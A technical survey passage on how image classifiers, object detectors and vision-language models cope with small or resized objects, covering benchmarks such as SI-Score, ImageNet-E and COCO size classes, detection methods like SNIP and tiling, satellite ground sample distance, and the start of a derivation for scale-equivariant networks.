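*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2021) introduced SI-Score, a set of composite images in which object size, position and rotation vary separately. The images show 614 objects from 62 classes, cut from photographs and pasted onto 867 nature backgrounds with no prominent objects. In the size test, each object is upright and centred, and covers from 1% to 100% of the image area in steps of 1%. In a 224×224-pixel image, a square object is 22 pixels wide at 1% of the area, 100 at 20% and 142 at 40%.

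Each object appears on two backgrounds, which at 100 sizes would make 122,800 images. The released set has 92,884 because Djolonga and colleagues kept only images that contain at least 95% of the object. Most of the missing images are probably at large sizes, where a long object such as a snake extends beyond the frame. If so, the mix of objects changes with size, and directly comparing accuracy on the smallest and largest objects is risky. Comparing two models at the same size avoids this problem.

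Djolonga and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with ResNet-101x3, a deeper network with layers three times as wide, after training them on about 1 million to 13 million photos. Accuracy varied less across object sizes with more training photos and with the larger network. The improvement was greatest for objects that cover 10–20% of the image. Larger training sets probably contain more small objects, which could explain the benefit of more photos, but the researchers didn't record object sizes in the training photos, so they couldn't separate this explanation from a general benefit of more data.

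Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) studied robustness in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, using over 7 million images with controlled changes in pose, position, background, lighting and size. The best models of the time were not robust to changes in size. Models had to see a considerable share of objects vary during training before they became robust to variation in the rest.

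To study input resolution, Djolonga and colleagues used real photos instead of composites. Their test sets included ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual poses and cluttered rooms, and ImageNet-A, a collection of photos that ResNet models misclassify. They ran each model at eight resolutions from 64 to 768 pixels. The best resolution usually gave much higher accuracy than the standard one, and the brief retraining that Touvron and colleagues had proposed often raised accuracy further. But they picked the best resolution from the test results, which a user with unlabelled photos can't do.

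Two networks with the same overall design can differ in which object sizes they handle well. *SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) compared a ResNet-50 that uses batch normalisation with one that uses group normalisation, which computes its averages from each image alone instead of from the training set. The network with group normalisation was more accurate on small objects but less accurate on objects that cover at least 40% of the image. Objects in most practical scenes are smaller than that, so Yung and colleagues consider group normalisation the better trade-off, though they tested only networks trained on ImageNet.

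Convolutional networks and vision transformers matched on ImageNet accuracy differed little in how well they handled changes in object size. With a larger training set, the two types did about equally well, and with ImageNet alone, the convolutional network did slightly better on small objects. Matching is important because models that score higher on ImageNet tend to score higher on every robustness test, so a difference in accuracy can hide an effect of architecture or be mistaken for one.

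### Objects resized in their own scenes

*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) resized animals in ImageNet photos but kept each one in its original scene, since an unusual setting may itself confuse a classifier. The researchers removed the animal from a photo, filled the hole, resized the animal and blended it back in with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The photos came from 373 animal classes, and most models classified the originals with over 90% accuracy.

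The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four models lost. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and ViT-B is a vision transformer. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet labels. In the last column, the animal covers 5% of the image and is also moved to a random position.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | As large as fits | 10% of image | 8% | 5% | 5%, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
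| ResNet-50 | 92.7% | 2.7 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 21.3 | 26.5 |
| ViT-B | 95.4% | 0.6 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 14.5 | 18.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.4% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| CLIP | 80.0% | 3.3 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 25.3 | 28.9 |

Across 16 models, the average loss was about 18 points when the animal covered 5% of the image. A square object of that size is 50 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. Enlarging the animals caused a much smaller loss, which fits Touvron and colleagues' finding that random crops make objects appear larger in training than in testing.

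The last column shows why a size test should hold position fixed. Moving an already small animal lowered ResNet-50's score by another 5 points, a drop that would be mistaken for an effect of size if position also varied. ResNet-50 lost 2.0 points and CLIP lost 4.9 even when Li and colleagues only added noise to the photos and removed it with the diffusion model, without deliberately changing the animals or backgrounds. Part of CLIP's loss at every size may therefore come from the blending.

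Shrinking an animal also removes detail, and Li and colleagues didn't train a second network on small animals to measure how much that loss lowers accuracy. Comparing the models gives a partial answer. ConvNeXt-B correctly classified 87% of the images with the smallest animals and ResNet-50 only 71%, so those images held enough information, in the animal or its surroundings, for ResNet-50 to have done considerably better.

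Training for other kinds of robustness didn't reliably help. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes (tiny alterations designed to mislead a network) lost 25.5 points at the smallest size. One trained on stylised pictures, to make it rely on shape instead of texture, lost 24.2. Both did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained with a heavy mix of standard augmentations lost only 17.5.

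### Small objects in generated scenes

More recent tests cover models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images with text. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) built a dataset, COVAR, from 33 ImageNet classes. An image-editing model placed each object in 20 kinds of setting, from beaches to kitchens, and the team then varied the object's size, viewpoint, position and rotation. They tested 18 versions of CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2.

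The best model's accuracy on COVAR fell from 65.2% on images with new backgrounds to 39.3% on images with resized objects. Twelve of the 18 models, including the best one at 36.7%, scored even lower on changed viewpoints, although Agarwal and colleagues call size the most challenging change. COVAR measures the effect of size in scenes that are already unusual, and the new backgrounds alone had lowered one standard CLIP model's accuracy by 24 points on average.

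Changes in object size stood out because they led to more errors driven by the background. A model that can't identify a tiny airship, for example, may well base its answer on the railway track beneath it. Agarwal and colleagues hid groups of patches from the model to find which regions most affected its answer, then checked whether those regions lay on the object or the background. When the objects changed size, the share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.9% to 30.4% for the best model, and from 23.6% to 50.7% for a smaller model with 32-pixel patches.

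Some of that increase may come from the method. When an object is small, nearly all of the image is background, so an influential region is more likely to fall there by chance. A 32-pixel patch is also more likely than a 16-pixel patch to include background along with a small object, which could partly explain why models with smaller patches were found to rely less on the background.

Higher input resolution had a small and uneven effect on the resized objects. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 improved from 28.3% at 224 pixels to 31.8% at 336, but a SigLIP 2 model fell from 37.8% at 384 pixels to 36.4% at 512. *CIVET* (2025) reports that shrinking objects to a quarter of their regular size usually lowered the accuracy of models that answer questions about images.

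### Zooming into real photographs

Cropping and enlarging a photograph avoids pasted edges and generated backgrounds. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, made 324 versions of every test photo. They resized the photo so that its shorter side had one of 36 lengths between 10 and 1,024 pixels, then cut a 224-pixel square around each of nine points. They filled any empty part of the square with black. They counted a photo as solved if the classifier labelled at least one version correctly.

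By this measure, ResNet-50 scored 96.8% on ImageNet, up from 75.8% with the standard crop. AlexNet, a 2012 network, scored 90.0%, up from 56.2%. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that later classifiers may have improved largely at locating the relevant part of an image, and less at classifying it.

Counting the best of 324 attempts is generous, because independent random guesses among ImageNet's 1,000 labels would include the right one 28% of the time. ImageNet-A has only 200 labels, so random guesses would succeed 80% of the time, and ResNet-50's 66.7% on that set is no evidence that zooming helps. The ImageNet result is more convincing because ResNet-50 still reached 94.5% when Taesiri and colleagues used only 36 of the versions. Random guesses would succeed less than 4% of the time with that many attempts. They chose those 36 by checking which ones gave correct answers, but used the same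 36 for every photo.

Finding the right zoom is much harder without knowing the correct label. Taesiri and colleagues modified MEMO, a method that adjusts a network to each test photo until its average prediction over 16 altered copies is confident. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.5% when the alterations were random zooms, and to 77.3% with MEMO's usual mix of distortions. The method therefore misses most of the 21-point gain from ideal zooming.

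The gain also comes partly from changes other than size. A crop can remove a cat from a photo labelled "dog", and it can move an off-centre dog into the middle. Taesiri and colleagues report that zooming in is more useful than zooming out. For ResNet-50, 7.6% of ImageNet photos could be solved only by zooming in and 0.4% only by zooming out. But 26 of the 36 lengths zoom in and only nine zoom out, so there were almost three times as many chances to succeed by zooming in.

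Zooming in revealed that two popular robustness tests, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, are biased towards small objects in the centre of the photo. Enlarging each ImageNet-A photo and cropping its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from under 1% to 14.6%. Any alteration would probably have raised accuracy somewhat, since the photos were chosen because ResNet models misclassified them. Even so, a better score on either test may reflect better handling of small central objects rather than of the odd poses and appearances that the tests are meant to cover.

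Zooming to the centre helped all the classifiers trained on ImageNet but not CLIP, which did better when some background remained. Cropping makes the object larger but also removes context, so the same crop can help one model and hurt another.

Taesiri and colleagues then built ImageNet-Hard, a dataset of 10,980 images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified in all 324 zoomed versions. In 2023 the best classifier they tested, an EfficientNet with 800-pixel input, scored 39.0%, and ResNet-50 scored 14.7%. CLIP scored 1.9% because they had chosen images it misclassified. They estimate that 14.7% of the labels are wrong or doubtful, so some errors on this set are not failures of recognition.

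### Does ordinary accuracy predict tolerance to shrinking?

These tests suggest that better classifiers cope better with small objects. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, looked for a numerical rule behind that pattern. The study covers 20 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, with between 3.5 and 88.6 million parameters, the learned numbers in a network. Kirupakaran measured each model's accuracy A(s) as the relative image scale s fell from its normal value of 1, then divided it by the model's normal accuracy:

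$$R(s) = \frac{A(s)}{A(1)}$$

The characteristic scale is the smallest scale at which a model keeps at least a chosen fraction τ of its normal accuracy:

$$S = \min\{s : R(s) \geq \tau\}$$

A low S means that the model tolerates more shrinking. Across the 20 models, S had a correlation of −0.890 with normal accuracy, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The fitted line is

$$S = 1.639 - 1.282A$$

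with A written as a fraction. A classifier with 70% accuracy has a predicted S of 0.74, and one with 80% accuracy has 0.61. If the normal input is 224 pixels wide, those values correspond to 166 and 137 pixels. The line can't hold for weak models, because it passes 1, the full image size, at an accuracy of just under 50%.

The correlation stayed between −0.857 and −0.914 when Kirupakaran removed the models one at a time, so it doesn't depend on any single model. The number of parameters alone explained 37% of the variation in S, but adding it to normal accuracy raised the explained share only from 79.2% to 79.3%, which isn't evidence of an additional effect (p = 0.80). Architecture family didn't add a statistically significant effect either, but two of the seven families had only one model each, so the study had little power to detect one.

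Kirupakaran doesn't specify how the images were shrunk or whether they were enlarged back to full size before entering the network, so it's unclear which kind of size change was tested. If they were enlarged, S measures tolerance to lost detail, as in Pathak and colleagues' experiments. If the networks received smaller images, S also includes the effects of pooling over fewer values and stretching position embeddings. In both cases the object keeps its share of the frame, so the result may not apply to a distant object in a normal scene.

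The paper also gives no value for τ, and the choice could change which model looks more robust. Suppose one model keeps 95% of its accuracy at a scale of 0.6 and 40% at 0.3, while another keeps 88% and 60%. The first model has the lower S if τ is 90%, but the second does if τ is 50%.

Kirupakaran's ranking of models by their tolerance relative to accuracy is reversed. The paper subtracts the S predicted by the fitted line from each model's actual S and interprets a positive difference as greater tolerance. But the paper defines S so that a higher value means the model needs a larger image, so a positive difference means less tolerance. Swin-T, a vision transformer that the paper lists as the most tolerant for its accuracy, is therefore the least tolerant (+0.057), and MobileNetV2 is the most tolerant (−0.055). The error doesn't affect the correlation or the fitted line.

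Dividing by normal accuracy may create some of the correlation. Suppose two models both lose 8 points at a certain scale, one falling from 70% to 62% and the other from 80% to 72%. The weaker model keeps 88.6% of its accuracy and the stronger one keeps 90%, so only the stronger model passes when τ is 90%.

Pathak and colleagues found a more extreme problem with such ratios. A model that scored 2.7% on a set of aircraft photos, where guessing gives 1%, fell to 1% when the images shrank to 16 pixels. It had kept 37% of its accuracy, among the highest ratios in their study, because it had almost nothing to lose. They multiply the ratio by

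$$1 - e^{-200E^2}$$

where E is the model's normal accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. For the aircraft photos E is 0.017, which reduces the 37% to about 2%. ImageNet classifiers with 70% accuracy are so far above chance that the correction leaves their ratios unchanged, so this problem doesn't affect Kirupakaran's results.

A correlation across 20 pretrained models can't show that raising accuracy makes a model more tolerant of shrunken objects. Newer classifiers often combine new designs with longer training and stronger augmentation, any of which could improve both accuracy and tolerance. The models are also not independent, since five are ResNets and five are EfficientNets.

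Enlarging a network may make it more tolerant even if, as Kirupakaran found, parameter count adds nothing to the prediction once accuracy is included. This would happen if whatever makes a larger network more accurate also makes it more tolerant. It would also reconcile Kirupakaran's finding with the results of Pathak and colleagues, who found that larger models kept more of their accuracy on low-resolution images but didn't hold normal accuracy constant. Djolonga and colleagues came closer to testing cause by changing the amount of training data while keeping the network the same. A similar experiment for accuracy would train one network in several ways and measure whether the more accurate versions also tolerate smaller images.

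## Small objects in detectors and vision-language models

A classifier gives one label to a whole photo, and the photographer has usually made the subject large. A detector has to find every object in the frame, which in a street scene may include a bus 400 pixels wide and a pedestrian 15 pixels wide. Singh and Davis report that the smallest tenth of objects in COCO have a scale of 0.024 relative to the image and the largest tenth 0.472, a ratio of almost 20 to 1.

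Object size has long mattered more in detection than in classification. In 2014 the organisers of ImageNet's annual competition correlated programs' performance on each class of object with the class's mean object scale, which is the average share of the image that the object fills. The correlation was 0.14 for classification, 0.40 for localisation, which also requires a box around the object, and 0.41 for detection. Object scale therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in performance between classes in classification and 17% in detection, based on the squares of those correlations.

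### Few cells, strict boxes

A detector makes its predictions from a grid of feature cells, each summarising one part of the image. On a grid with one cell every 32 pixels, a car 90 pixels wide spans about three cells, but a car 22.5 pixels wide is narrower than a single cell, so that cell also covers some of the road.

Small objects can also contribute too little to training. Many detectors start from anchors, a fixed set of candidate boxes or positions, and learn from the anchors that match a true box. In the detector that Singh and Davis examined, only 30% of the true boxes in COCO had an anchor that met the usual overlap requirement. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a family of fast detectors with an added rule that gives tiny boxes enough anchors. Setting the rule's reference size to 16 reduced the number of missed objects, but setting it to 8 lowered accuracy on small objects.

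Scoring is also stricter for small objects. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box (the shared area divided by the combined area) exceeds a threshold. COCO uses ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. For a square object 16 pixels wide, a box placed 3 pixels too far to the right has an overlap of 0.68, which passes four thresholds. For an object 160 pixels wide, the same error gives an overlap of 0.96, which passes all ten.

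In COCO, an object is small if its area in the original photo is below 32 × 32 pixels, medium if it is up to 96 × 96, and large above that. Detectors get an average precision (AP) score for each size class, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when they miss objects or report false ones. *GTR* (2026) compares recent detectors that run in a few milliseconds per image.

| Detector | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
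|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26-S | 47.8 | 29.1 | 52.5 | 64.3 |
| GTR-S | 53.6 | 36.4 | 58.3 | 70.2 |
| YOLO26-X | 56.9 | 41.3 | 61.2 | 72.7 |
| RF-DETR-X | 58.6 | 40.3 | 63.9 | 76.2 |
| GTR-L | 58.9 | 42.4 | 64.0 | 76.0 |
| D-FINE-X | 59.3 | 42.3 | 64.2 | 76.4 |

Scores are 31 to 36 points lower on small objects than on large ones. A leading 2017 detector, which Singh and Davis used as a baseline, scored 18.5 on small objects and 52.5 on large ones, a gap of 34 points. In the nine years since, the score on small objects has more than doubled and the gap has stayed about the same, although the older and newer results come from different COCO test photos.

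More training data improves detection of small objects most. When *GTR* pretrained its smallest detector on Objects365, another large collection of photos with labelled boxes, the score rose by 5.3 points on small objects and 2.8 on medium ones, but didn't change on large ones.

### Larger inputs and image pyramids

The simplest remedy is to enlarge the image. Raising GTR-S's input from 640 to 1,280 pixels per side improved its score on small objects from 36.4 to 42.4 and on medium ones from 58.3 to 61.0. Its score on large objects stayed at about 70, and the time per image rose from 1.2 to 2.5 milliseconds. A typical COCO photo is 640 × 480 pixels, so enlarging it adds no detail. The gain must come from spreading each object over more feature cells.

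Another way to get more cells is to build a network that skips fewer pixels. Singh and Davis trained such a network on 48-pixel images. It beat an ordinary network trained only on sharp images, but not an ordinary network trained first on sharp images and then on enlarged, blurry ones. Filters learned from large, detailed objects seem to be a good starting point for recognising small, blurry ones.

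Enlarging everything can make big objects too big, so an image pyramid uses several copies of the image at different sizes. The detector runs on each copy, then software converts the resulting boxes back to the original coordinates and merges them to remove duplicates. Singh and Davis used three sizes, with the shorter side at 480, 800 and 1,400 pixels. Testing on all three instead of only the middle one raised the score on small objects from 16.3 to 19.5 and the overall score from 34.5 to 35.9. For a 640 × 480 photo, the three copies together have 4.4 times as many pixels as the middle one.

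The benefit is smaller for a detector that already takes very large inputs. A detector built on *DINOv3* scored 65.6 on COCO with the shorter side at 2,048 pixels. Using eight sizes from 1,536 to 2,880 raised the score to 66.1 but required processing nearly ten times as many pixels.

### Feature pyramids

A feature pyramid avoids processing the image several times by reusing layers the network already computes. As a convolutional network gets deeper, its layers go from responding to simple patterns to responding to whole objects, but their grids become coarser. The feature pyramid enlarges the deep layers' output, combines it with the output of earlier layers, and makes predictions from several grids. GTR, for example, resizes the outputs of its 4th, 8th and 12th blocks to grids with one cell every 8, 16 and 32 pixels, and merges them. A car 22.5 pixels wide then spans almost three cells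 on the finest grid.

In the results Singh and Davis collected, Mask R-CNN, which has a feature pyramid, scored 22.1 on small objects, while the 2017 baseline without one scored 18.5. On large objects, Mask R-CNN scored slightly lower, at 51.2 against 52.5. The pyramid may not account for the whole difference, because the two also used different networks and Mask R-CNN was trained on object outlines as well as boxes.

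Singh and Davis argue that a feature pyramid doesn't help enough with very small objects. An object 25 pixels wide is only 50 pixels wide after the image doubles in size, but the deep layers were trained on ImageNet pictures 224 pixels wide. If those layers don't recognise the object, enlarging their output won't help. Their best detectors used image pyramids instead, and one reached an overall score of 44.4 without a feature pyramid.

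### Training on suitable sizes only

An image pyramid changes object sizes at test time but does not determine which sizes to train the detector on. Singh and Davis trained one detector in five ways and measured its score on small objects in images enlarged to 1,400 × 2,000 pixels.

| Training images | AP on small objects |
|---|---|
| 800 × 1,400, all objects | 19.6 |
| 1,400 × 2,000, all objects | 19.9 |
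| 1,400 × 2,000, only objects under 80 px in the original | 16.4 |
| Several sizes, all objects | 19.5 |
| Several sizes, only objects of suitable size in each (SNIP) | 21.4 |

Matching the training size to the test size raised the score by only 0.3 points. Singh and Davis attribute the small gain to the medium and large objects, which become too big to classify at that size and disrupt training. Removing those objects lowered the score, because the detector lost about 30% of its training examples and much of the variety in appearance and pose.

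SNIP, short for Scale Normalization for Image Pyramids, trains on every object, but only in copies of the image where the object has a suitable size. In the largest copy, the classifier learns from objects up to 80 pixels wide in the original photo. In the middle copy the range is 40 to 160 pixels, and in the smallest it is 120 and above. SNIP therefore uses an object 30 pixels wide in a 640 × 480 photo only in the largest copy, where it is 88 pixels wide. During training, objects outside a copy's range count neither as objects nor as background. At test time, the detector runs on all three copies and discards any box outside the range for its copy.

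SNIP raised the overall score to 37.8, from 35.9 for the same detector tested on an ordinary image pyramid. The score for large objects also rose, from 48.5 to 50.1. Training at several sizes without SNIP's restriction slightly lowered the overall score, to 35.6.

SNIP doubled the training time per pass through the data, and a version with a larger network needed about 0.9 seconds per image at test time. Singh, Najibi and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Normalized Image Pyramids with AutoFocus for Object Detection*, reduced both times. They train only on fixed-size regions likely to contain objects, which makes training up to three times faster. At test time the objects' positions are unknown, so the detector starts with a small copy of the image, predicts where objects may be, and processes only those regions in the larger copies. This makes testing 2.5 to 5 times faster, but the detector may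 miss any object that isn't visible in the small copy.

### Slicing large images

Aerial photos are often too large to process whole at full resolution. Suppose a swimmer is 40 pixels wide in a drone photo of 5,456 × 3,632 pixels. If software shrinks the photo to 640 pixels wide, the swimmer shrinks to less than 5 pixels. Sliced inference instead cuts the photo into overlapping tiles, runs the detector on each tile at full resolution, and merges the resulting boxes. The swimmer remains 40 pixels wide, and the overlap makes it likely that any small object fits entirely within at least one tile.

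Tiling takes more computation because the detector runs once per tile. With 640-pixel tiles that overlap by 128 pixels, this photo needs 11 × 7 = 77 runs instead of one. Tiling also makes large objects harder to detect. A ship longer than a tile never appears whole, so users often add a run on the shrunken photo.

*Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) adapts the tiling to the drone's altitude, because not every photo needs such fine slicing. It uses SeaDronesSee, a set of photos of people and boats at sea taken from heights of 9 metres or more. Thousands of the photos had no recorded altitude. The researchers estimated that most of these were taken from above 200 metres, based on the apparent size of boats that also appear in other photos.

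### Testing from farther away

Researchers working with aerial and satellite images describe scale by ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a camera pointing straight down, it equals Z/f. The camera with f = 1,000 has a ground sample distance of 10 centimetres at a height of 100 metres, so a car 1.8 metres wide spans 18 pixels. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, the same car spans 6 pixels, and with 10-metre pixels it spans less than a fifth of a pixel.

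Detectors do much worse on aerial photos than on ordinary ones. DEIMv2-L scores 56.0 on COCO (*GTR*) but 24.7 on VisDrone, a collection of drone photos (*FSDC-DETR*, 2026). The detector introduced in *FSDC-DETR* reaches 31.1 on VisDrone, with 21.0 on small objects and 58.1 on large ones. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports drops of 30% and 50% for two older detectors. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of distance, because aerial photos also show objects from above and often in dense crowds.

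*Drone Detection Using a Low-Power Neuromorphic Virtual Tripwire* (2025) varied distance more directly, by recording a flying drone at heights of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 metres with an event camera, which reports changes in brightness instead of taking frames. The researchers trained separate networks for each height and tested them at all five. Networks trained at 5 or 10 metres did best at their own height and reasonably well at the others. Those trained at 15 metres or more did poorly everywhere, even at their own height, probably because the recordings held too little information to learn from. Matching the training distance to the test distance therefore does not always give the best results.

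The same limit appears in satellite images. *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (2025) trained a model to find structures such as tanks in images at several ground sample distances. At 10 metres per pixel, the model failed completely on many objects, even though it had trained on images at that resolution. At 1.5 metres per pixel, results on satellite images were close to those on aerial images, which suggests the ground sample distance mattered more than the type of camera.

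*When Bigger is Worse* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Shermeyer and Van Etten in which average precision fell from 0.53 at 30 centimetres per pixel to 0.11 at 4.8 metres per pixel. Software that enlarged the 30-centimetre images to 15 centimetres per pixel, filling in plausible detail, raised the score by 13% to 36%. As with COCO, more pixels per object helped even though the added pixels contained no new information from the camera.

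### Training on degraded satellite images

A model can also fail on coarse images that still hold enough detail. In *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?*, Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers on sharp satellite images, then tested them on images that had been shrunk by factors of 2, 4 and 8 and enlarged back to full size. In the LEVIR-CD task, the model marks buildings that have changed between two photos of the same place, and only the second photo loses detail. In the UC Merced task, it names the type of land use.

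The table compares models trained only on sharp images with models also trained on degraded copies. The LEVIR-CD score is F1, which falls with both missed and false detections.

| Task | Training images | Full detail | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEVIR-CD, F1 | Sharp only | 90.6 | 87.6 | 50.4 | 2.0 |
| LEVIR-CD, F1 | Sharp and degraded | 89.9 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 87.7 |
| UC Merced, accuracy | Sharp only | 98.7% | 97.9% | 84.3% | 46.0% |
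| UC Merced, accuracy | Sharp and degraded | 95.3% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 91.8% |

At one eighth of the original detail, a typical changed area in LEVIR-CD is only about four measurements wide. That was evidently enough to detect changes, since training on degraded copies raised the score from 2.0 to 87.7. The low initial score was almost entirely due to the model's failure to generalise to degraded images. Training on degraded copies lowered scores on sharp images by 0.7 points for LEVIR-CD and 3.4 for UC Merced.

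The experiment has two limits. The degraded training copies used the same three factors as the test, so the second model was trained on every level of blur in the test. The test images were also restored to full size, so the buildings kept their apparent size.

Resizing images during pretraining, the earlier training stage that uses no labels, didn't give the same protection. Variety in the labelled images seemed to help. On CDD, a change-detection set whose images range from 3 centimetres to 1 metre per pixel, a model trained without degraded copies still scored 79.2 at one eighth of the detail. Robustness on one task also doesn't reliably predict robustness on another. Without degraded copies, DINOv2 kept 97.3% accuracy on UC Merced at one eighth of the detail, but fell to 19.3% on RESISC45, another land-use set.

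### Giving the model the ground sample distance

Satellite images usually come with a known ground sample distance, which a model can use to tell a small nearby thing from a large distant one. Reed, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-MAE*, built it into the position codes of a vision transformer. A standard code turns a patch's place in its row, p, into a list of D numbers made from sine and cosine waves. Reed and colleagues multiply the place by the ground sample distance g, relative to a reference G of 1 metre:

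$$v(p, 2i) = \sin\left(\frac{g}{G}\cdot\frac{p}{10000^{2i/D}}\right)$$

where i picks out one entry in the list. At 0.3 metres per pixel, patch 20 gets the code for 20 × 0.3 = 6. At 0.6 metres per pixel, patch 10 gets the same code. If both images start at the same place on the ground, the code now marks a position in metres instead of pixels.

Scale-MAE learns by reconstructing hidden patches, once as a coarse image and once as fine detail. Reed and colleagues tested it on eight image collections, shrinking the test images to as little as an eighth of their width and classifying each one by finding the most similar training images. Averaged over all sizes, Scale-MAE scored 5.6 points higher than SatMAE and 2.4 points higher than ConvMAE, two models that learn in a similar way. In a smaller experiment, adding only the new position codes to an ordinary model raised accuracy more on half-size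 images (from 72.8% to 75.4%) than on full-size ones (from 77.8% to 78.5%).

Varied training images may make such codes unnecessary. *Cross-Scale MAE* (2024) found that the codes and training at several scales each improved SatMAE. But adding the codes to its own model, which was already trained at several scales, lowered accuracy. The paper suggests that the codes had become redundant, which would explain why accuracy did not improve, but not why it fell.

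In detection, scale information mainly helps with small objects. *LEVIRDet* (2026) gave a satellite detector information about ground sample distance, and its score rose from 16.3 to 18.1 on small objects and from 43.1 to 43.9 on medium ones, but fell from 68.9 to 67.4 on large ones. The model can also estimate the ground sample distance from the image, which is useful when the record is missing.

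### Questions about small objects

Vision-language models have to find a small object and also answer a question about it. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026), Han, Chen and colleagues tested 15 of these models in April 2026 with 18,204 multiple-choice questions about objects of at most 1,024 pixels in area. The questions cover which kinds of object are present, how many there are and where they are. The best model overall, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 58.97%, compared with 82.50% for people and 25% for guessing.

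Han and colleagues also compared versions of one model, InternVL3.5, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

| Images | InternVL3.5, 1 billion | InternVL3.5, 14 billion | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 55.71% | 59.53% | 65.59% | 84.92% |
| Aerial | 51.20% | 58.55% | 58.55% | 82.67% |
| Underwater | 53.73% | 57.51% | 63.73% | 78.57% |

Increasing the number of parameters fourteenfold raised scores by 4 to 7 points, but scores didn't rise steadily with size. On driving images, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 51.00%, below the smallest version, largely because it correctly answered only 19.12% of the questions about which kinds of object were present. Fine-tuning helped even less. After training on 11,226 similar questions, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained 1.7 points on driving images and 1.3 on underwater ones.

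Some of these scores probably depend more on the question format than on vision. On driving images, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters answered 87% of the location questions correctly, while the newer and larger Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, scored 25%, the same as guessing. The two models may write coordinates differently. VLM-R1, the best model on driving images, leads only because of the location questions. Without them, it averages 60.8%, while the largest InternVL3.5 averages 66.4%.

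The human scores are also rough. Each score on driving images is a multiple of 1/21, so people probably answered only about 21 questions of each type. Because all the questions concern small objects, the benchmark can't measure how much better the same models would do on large ones.

### Missing detail or misplaced attention

A vision-language model can miss a small object because its input has lost the detail, or because its attention gives too little weight to the object's location. Larger inputs address the loss of detail. Some encoders accept an image at its native resolution, and many models use tiling, which cuts the image into squares, encodes each one separately, and adds a small copy of the whole image for context. A photo of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels fills 63 tiles of 448 × 448 pixels. The object keeps all its pixels, but the model has to find it among 63 times as many tokens as one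 tile produces.

Model-chosen cropping is meant to solve both problems. The model receives a shrunken image and picks a region to enlarge, software cuts that region out of the original file, and the model answers from the crop. For the car in Vohra and Xu's drone photo, a crop small enough to need no shrinking would show the car at its full width of 20 pixels. But the model has to choose the right region from the shrunken image, where the car is only about 6 pixels wide, and each crop adds another step.

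*Can't Find Waldo* separates the two causes by adding blank borders, which change how hard an object is to find but leave its pixels alone. The results of Han and colleagues allow a rougher comparison, because they asked all six types of question about each image. On driving images, GPT-5.2 scored 45% on listing the kinds of small object present, but 87% on counting objects of a named kind. People scored 76% and 81% respectively. The images had the same detail for both tasks, so knowing what to search for may have helped the model, though the wrong options may also have been easier to rule out in the counting questions. On aerial images, the largest InternVL3.5 scored about 57% on both tasks.

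Enlarging a crop can also cause errors. Saxena and colleagues found that upsampling was among the three most damaging of their graded alterations on a general visual question-answering test. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The largest drop from any alteration was 26 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 29 points for the 30-billion-parameter version.

Moving the camera closer captures detail that cropping cannot add. *TDBench* (2025) tested vision-language models on simulated drone views from 5 to 150 metres up, all at the same image resolution. Accuracy generally fell with height, but the best height rose with object size, from 5 metres for bicycles and motorcycles to 10 for cars and 15 for trucks and buses. A larger object must be farther away to appear the same size, so these results are consistent with the models working best when objects fall within a certain range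 of sizes in pixels.

*Alt-UAV* (2026) applies this to a drone that searches for a described target. The drone climbs only as high as it must to survey the ground, because recognition gets worse with height. When the model finds a possible match or gives an uncertain result, the drone flies to a position with a clear line of sight at a suitable distance and angle, and checks again before landing.

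## How scale-equivariant networks are built

Like image pyramids, scale-equivariant networks examine an image at several scales, computing a response for every position and scale. Unlike pyramids, they come with a mathematical guarantee that resizing the input only shifts these responses along the scale axis. If the guarantee holds, a network that has learned to recognise a car at one size also recognises it at others.

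### A shift along the scale axis

Jansson and Lindeberg derive the shift in a few lines. Let φ be any image network, and let S_s be the operation that enlarges an image by a factor s, or shrinks it if s is below 1. The same φ runs on many resized copies of an image f, one for each value of s. Each of these runs is a scale channel, and its output is

$$\Gamma(f)(s) = \varphi(S_s f)$$

Now suppose the whole image grows by a factor t. Channel s receives an image enlarged first by t and then by s, which is the same as enlarging the original by st. Therefore

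$$\Gamma(S_t f)(s) = \varphi(S_s S_t f) = \varphi(S_{st} f) = \Gamma(f)(st)$$

When the input is scaled by t, channel s gives the output that channel st gave before. For example, if the channels resize the image by ½, 1 and 2, doubling the input's size shifts the outputs by one channel. This holds for any network φ, even one that performs poorly on unfamiliar sizes.

### Resizing the image or the filters

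A network can also keep the image as it is and resize the filters. In continuous theory the two approaches give the same result. Take a filter h and enlarge it by s, dividing its weights by s² so that their total stays the same. Substituting u = sv in the convolution gives

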